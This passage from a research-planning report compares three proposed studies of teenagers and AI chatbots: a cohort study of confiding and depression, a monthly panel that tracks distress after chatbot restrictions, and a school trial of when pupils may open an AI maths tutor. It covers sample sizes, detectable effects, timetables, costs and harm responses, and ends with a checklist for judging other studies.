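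**Question.** Are teenagers who confide in a chatbot on at least four days a month more depressed a year later than similar teenagers who don't?

**Sample.** The members of Britain's best-known cohorts are too old for this study, but two newer cohorts follow secondary school pupils. According to the UK government's feasibility study, Growing up in the 2020s has begun recording some members' app use, and Born in Bradford's Age of Wonder planned to test TikTok data donation. The plan assumes a cohort like these, with 4,000 members aged 13 to 15 who answer a survey every autumn from 2027 to 2029.

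**Measures.** The team adds the four chatbot questions suggested earlier to the cohort's own questions on depression, sleep and friends. It also invites members to donate their chat histories through the on-device program described earlier, which sends only labels for date and purpose. If 15% donate, about half the share of Australian families who agreed to phone tracking, the team gets 600 histories. About 100 donors aged 16 and over also share the text of their chats so people can check the labels.

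**Main analysis.** The team compares confiders with other members a year later, after adjusting for earlier depression and other confounders. If 10% of members drop out in the first year and 10% of the rest confide, the groups contain 360 and 3,240 teenagers. With depression scores that correlate 0.6 from year to year, the smallest detectable difference is

2.8 × √(1/360 + 1/3,240) × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.12 SD

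That is well below the one-point threshold of 0.2 SD. If a fifth of the teenagers who report confiding don't do so, a true difference of 0.20 SD will appear as about 0.16 SD, which the study can still detect. With the donors alone, the study could detect only differences of about 0.3 SD or more, so their histories are mainly a check on the questionnaire. The third survey allows a within-person analysis.

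**Timetable.** The second survey closes in December 2028, and the first one-year estimate appears in April 2029, 27 months after the ethics application. The team can meet that date only if it writes its analysis code in advance. The UK study allows 18 months for analysis and writing, and allowing the same time here would delay the result until mid-2030. A weaker result could come in spring 2028, when the team matches donors' old chats with depression scores already on file for the cohort.

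**Risk and response to harm.** Under US research rules, the questions and labels probably count as minimal risk, though an ethics committee may assess the shared text separately. A half-time clinician follows up worrying answers and screens the text as it arrives.

The **most likely cause of failure** is that the digital records will be too few or too poor. Some cohorts told the UK study's researchers that they might have to put recruitment and retention ahead of digital data. National Elf Service's *Smartphone bans in schools are not associated with better mental wellbeing* explains that researchers studying 30 English schools doubted the accuracy of pupils' phone data and used only self-reported phone use in the main analysis. Plan 1 would still be workable without good records, but nobody could check what teenagers said about their chatbot use.

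### Plan 2: a panel that is ready for sudden changes

**Question.** When a company or government restricts a chatbot for under-18s, does their distress rise or fall over the next three months?

**Sample.** The panel has 3,500 members, with 500 at each age from 13 to 19. Every year 500 members leave when they turn 20, and nearly 400 others drop out if the panel loses 1% a month. The team therefore has to recruit about 900 replacements a year.

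**Measures.** Members complete a three-minute check each month and a longer survey every six months. The monthly check covers depression, loneliness, sleep, days of confiding, and which chatbots and versions they use. The team also sends the main chatbots the monthly scripted messages described earlier.

**Main analysis.** The team uses difference-in-differences to compare users under 18 with users aged 18 and 19, averaging three monthly scores before the change and three after it. If any two monthly scores correlate 0.6, the change between those averages has a variance of 0.27, compared with 0.8 for the change between two single scores. If 80% of members answer and half of those use the affected chatbot, the groups contain 1,000 and 400 people:

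2.8 × √(0.27 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) = 0.09 SD

Because age checks are sometimes wrong, the team has to divide by 0.60 at the error rates assumed earlier, which raises the smallest detectable effect on those who lose the feature to 0.14 SD. For an app that only one member in ten uses, as with Character.AI, the smallest detectable effect is 0.32 SD.

**Timetable.** Monthly checks start in September 2027, so the team can study any change from December onwards. It needs three months of data after the change and four months for analysis, so the earliest causal result would come in July 2028, 18 months after the ethics application. Recruitment could easily delay this. *Technology Effects and Child Health* (Kollins, Flannery and Goetz, 2025) describes a study that combines device records with health measures. The study had enrolled nine people after its first month. Kollins and colleagues promised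 results for summer or autumn 2025, but later moved the first publication to spring 2026.

**Risk and response to harm.** The surveys probably count as minimal risk if someone responds promptly to reports of danger. At the flag rate assumed in the section on harm, 2,800 answers a month would produce about 180 flags. Handling them would require two trained evening responders and a half-time clinical psychologist to supervise them.

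This plan is most likely to fail if the next big change affects an app that few panel members use, or affects users of every age at once, which would leave no comparison group. The panel would still be useful because it would supply the monthly answers that the target trial described earlier requires.

### Plan 3: two ways of using an AI tutor

**Question.** Do pupils learn more maths over a school year if they have to work alone for ten minutes before they can use an AI tutor?

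All the schools use the same tutor, which gives hints instead of answers. In half of them, chosen at random, pupils can open it at the start of an exercise, and in the other half they have to wait. Waiting may make pupils think for themselves, while early help may stop them from giving up, so there is good reason to be unsure which is better (equipoise). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments, includes a similar comparison with 334 university students in Berlin. Some could use an AI tutor throughout a study session, and others only after ten minutes of reading alone.

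**Sample.** The team recruits 80 state schools with about 70 pupils aged 13 to 14 in each, or about 5,600 pupils in total. It expects 72 schools to finish, with 60 pupils in each taking both tests. The 10% loss of schools matches a central assumption in the Behavioural Insights Team's *NOMO Social Media* (2025), the protocol for a 51-school trial of an app that rewards pupils for using social media less. Some schools may leave before randomisation. Staunton and Welbourne report in *A randomised controlled trial of the effectiveness of the Action Tutoring Programme* that a trial designed for 62 schools had 58 at that point.

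**Measures.** Pupils take a standard maths test without AI in September and June. The team also records how pupils use the tutor and asks them how often they seek help from teachers and classmates. Schools should hold a code for each pupil so that the team can link their answers over time. The NOMO trial instead asked pupils to remember a secret phrase, and its planners expected to match only 60–80% of the final answers to earlier ones.

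**Main analysis.** The team compares June scores between the two groups of schools, adjusting for September scores. Suppose 20% of the variation in scores lies between schools and 80% within them. If September scores explain four fifths of the first part and half of the second, 0.04 and 0.4 remain:

2.8 × √(4/72 × (0.04 + 0.4/60)) = 0.14 SD

If September scores explain only 60% of the differences between schools, the figure rises to 0.19. A protocol should publish this kind of range. The Behavioural Insights Team, for example, gave a central estimate of 0.121 SD and a range from 0.064 to 0.152.

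**Timetable.** The team tests the tutor in four schools in summer 2027, runs the trial from September to June, and publishes in November 2028, 22 months after the ethics application. An earlier AI tutoring project also started small. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, in which human tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's messages with little or no editing. The follow-up trial has 1,525 pupils in ten schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

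**Risk and response to harm.** Both conditions resemble ordinary lessons, so the risk is probably minimal. But committees use different scales, and the Behavioural Insights Team rated its own trial "medium". A pupil may tell even an AI maths tutor that she wants to die, so pupils use the tutor only in lessons, when trained staff can read flagged messages immediately and call the school's safeguarding lead. This takes one full-time and one half-time member of staff for the year.

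The **most likely cause of failure** is a true difference smaller than 0.14 SD. In a Nigerian trial covered by the survey of experiments, 759 pupils practised English with or without a chatbot, and those who used the chatbot scored 0.21 SD higher on their usual school exam. Two versions of one tutor will probably differ by less than that. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a British trial with about 5,900 pupils that aims to detect a difference of 0.2 SD, but that trial compares an AI tutor with ordinary teaching.

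Assigning pupils individually would give more precise results. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) does this to compare two AI tutors, one of which knows each pupil's past mistakes. With 375 pupils per tutor, the expected chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD was 58.6%. But a teacher can't easily run a lesson in which half the class has to wait for help, and those pupils can look at a neighbour's screen.

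### What the plans would cost

The table assumes that a full-time member of staff costs £80,000 a year, including overheads.

| Cost | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | £700,000 (2.5 people, 3.5 years) | £600,000 (3 people, 2.5 years) | £960,000 (6 people, 2 years) |
| Responding to harm | £120,000 (0.5 people, 3 years) | £240,000 (1.5 people, 2 years) | £120,000 (1.5 people, 1 year) |
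| Payments to participants or schools | £36,000 (600 donors, £20 a year) | £269,000 (2,800 answers a month, £4 each) | £160,000 (£2,000 a school) |
| Recruitment or access | £100,000 (fee to the cohort) | £220,000 (4,400 people, £50 each) | Included in staff |
| Software, tests and training | £150,000 | £100,000 | £464,000 (tutor £224,000, tests £90,000, pilot and training £150,000) |
| Young advisers | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
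| Total | £1.14 million | £1.46 million | £1.73 million |

Allowing a quarter either way gives ranges of roughly £0.9–1.4 million, £1.1–1.8 million and £1.3–2.2 million.

The UK government study estimated that adding digital data to cohorts would cost £0.5–1.5 million, which is consistent with the cost of Plan 1. It didn't price a standing panel, but it estimated £300,000–500,000 for repeated short surveys and £0.5–1 million for natural experiments, or £0.8–1.5 million together. Plan 2's cost is near the top of that combined range, mainly because it includes paying for evening staff and two years of answers.

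Plan 3 costs less than the study's £2–4 million for a trial because it compares only two conditions, each a setting in existing software. The lower figure seems realistic because Born in Bradford lists a £1.2 million grant from Wellcome, a health research charity, for the six-week Bradford social media trial. That trial's full cost may be higher, since its ISRCTN entry also names Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research as a funder.

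Plan 3 would still be difficult to fund. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools, expects to spend up to £2.5 million across a whole set of studies, according to its *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. Plan 3 suits the EEF's interests, since its *Invitation to tender* seeks research on when handing mental work to AI helps or harms learning. But past EEF grants ranged from £90,000 to £1.5 million, Grants Online Local reports. OpenAI's limit of $1 million a project, or about £770,000 at $1.30 to the pound, would not cover any of the three plans.

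### Comparing the plans

| | Plan 1: cohort | Plan 2: panel | Plan 3: schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Depression after a year | Distress after three months | Maths after a school year |
| What decides the exposure | The teenager | A company or law, imperfectly | Chance |
| First causal estimate | April 2029 | July 2028 at the earliest | November 2028 |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.12 SD | 0.14 SD for those who lose a feature of a popular chatbot | 0.14 SD |
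| Probable risk category | Minimal, except perhaps shared text | Minimal | Minimal |
| Cost | £0.9–1.4 million | £1.1–1.8 million | £1.3–2.2 million |
| Most likely failure | Few usable chat records | A change that affects too few members, or all ages | A difference too small to detect |

A funder that can afford only one plan should choose Plan 2, because it depends on measuring teenagers' mood in the months before a ban, which nobody can do afterward. A team can run Plan 3 in any school year, and donated chats may let Plan 1 recover some data from earlier periods.

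### When the results agree or disagree

Plans 1 and 2 both concern mood, but teenagers' reasons for confiding could bias the results of Plan 1, while other changes happening at the same time could bias those of Plan 2. If both results point to harm, a single error is unlikely to explain them.

| Plan 1: confiders a year later | Plan 2: distress after a restriction | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
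| More depressed | Falls | The chatbot probably harms mood on average. |
| More depressed | No change, with a narrow margin of error | Unhappy teenagers probably choose chatbots. Harm that takes over three months to fade, or a switch to other apps, could also explain it. |
| No more depressed | Rises | The chatbot may help, or losing it may hurt for a while. Later surveys can separate the two. |
| No more depressed | No change | Any average effect is probably small. Rare, severe harm remains possible. |

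The teams should write such a table before they have results, as the Behavioural Insights Team did for the NOMO trial. For example, if pupils reported less distraction but no less social media use, it would not recommend expanding the app as a way to reduce use.

Comparing only whether results are statistically significant would exaggerate disagreement. If an effect is real and two studies each have an 80% chance of detecting it, exactly one of them will do so 32% of the time. Suppose Plan 1 finds that confiders are 0.15 SD more depressed, Plan 2 finds that losing the feature lowers distress by 0.05 SD, and only the first result is significant. The two results differ by 0.10 SD, with a margin of error of 0.13 SD, so both could reflect the same effect.

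Plan 3 can't settle a dispute about mood, because all its pupils use a maths tutor, but it can help test the explanation that AI replaces help from other people. In all three studies, researchers should ask teenagers how many people they turned to for help in the past week. The explanation becomes much more convincing if that number falls among confiders in Plan 1, rises after a restriction in Plan 2, and is lower in Plan 3 among pupils whose tutor is available immediately.

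### A checklist for judging someone else's study

An ethics committee should start with the rows on danger and refusal, and a funder should start with the rows on sample size and control. A journalist with only ten minutes should ask how the children came to use AI, which children are missing from the data, and how large the effect is.

| Ask | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of AI use did the study measure? | One defined use, such as confiding on four days a month | "AI use" or "screen time" |
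| What were the children like beforehand? | Mood and friendships measured before the use or change began | One survey, or memories of how they used to feel |
| How did they come to use AI, or lose it? | By chance, or through an outside event with a fair comparison group | By their own choice, yet the headline says "causes" |
| How do the researchers know what the children did? | Records checked against self-reports | Guessed hours, or a questionnaire about "addiction" |
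| Which products and dates does the result cover? | Named versions and months | "Chatbots" in general |
| Who is missing? | Figures for refusals and dropouts, including their earlier mood | Only the final sample size |
| Could the study find an effect that matters? | A threshold set in advance, with assumptions shown | "No effect" with a wide margin of error |
| How large is the effect? | Points on a known scale, with a margin of error | Only "significant" or "linked" |
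| Does the claim fit the design? | Average effects from cohorts and trials, rare harms from case-control studies or incident reports | "Safe for children" because an average didn't move |
| What happens when a child reports danger? | A named person responds within hours, including on Fridays | A helpline number and a monthly review |
| Can a child refuse or leave? | Yes, privately and without losing payment already earned | A parent's signature settles it |
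| Who controls the money, data and publication? | Researchers can publish without the funder's approval | The funder picks the outcome or can delay the paper |
| Does the paper match the registered plan? | Yes, or it explains every change | No plan, or a new main outcome |
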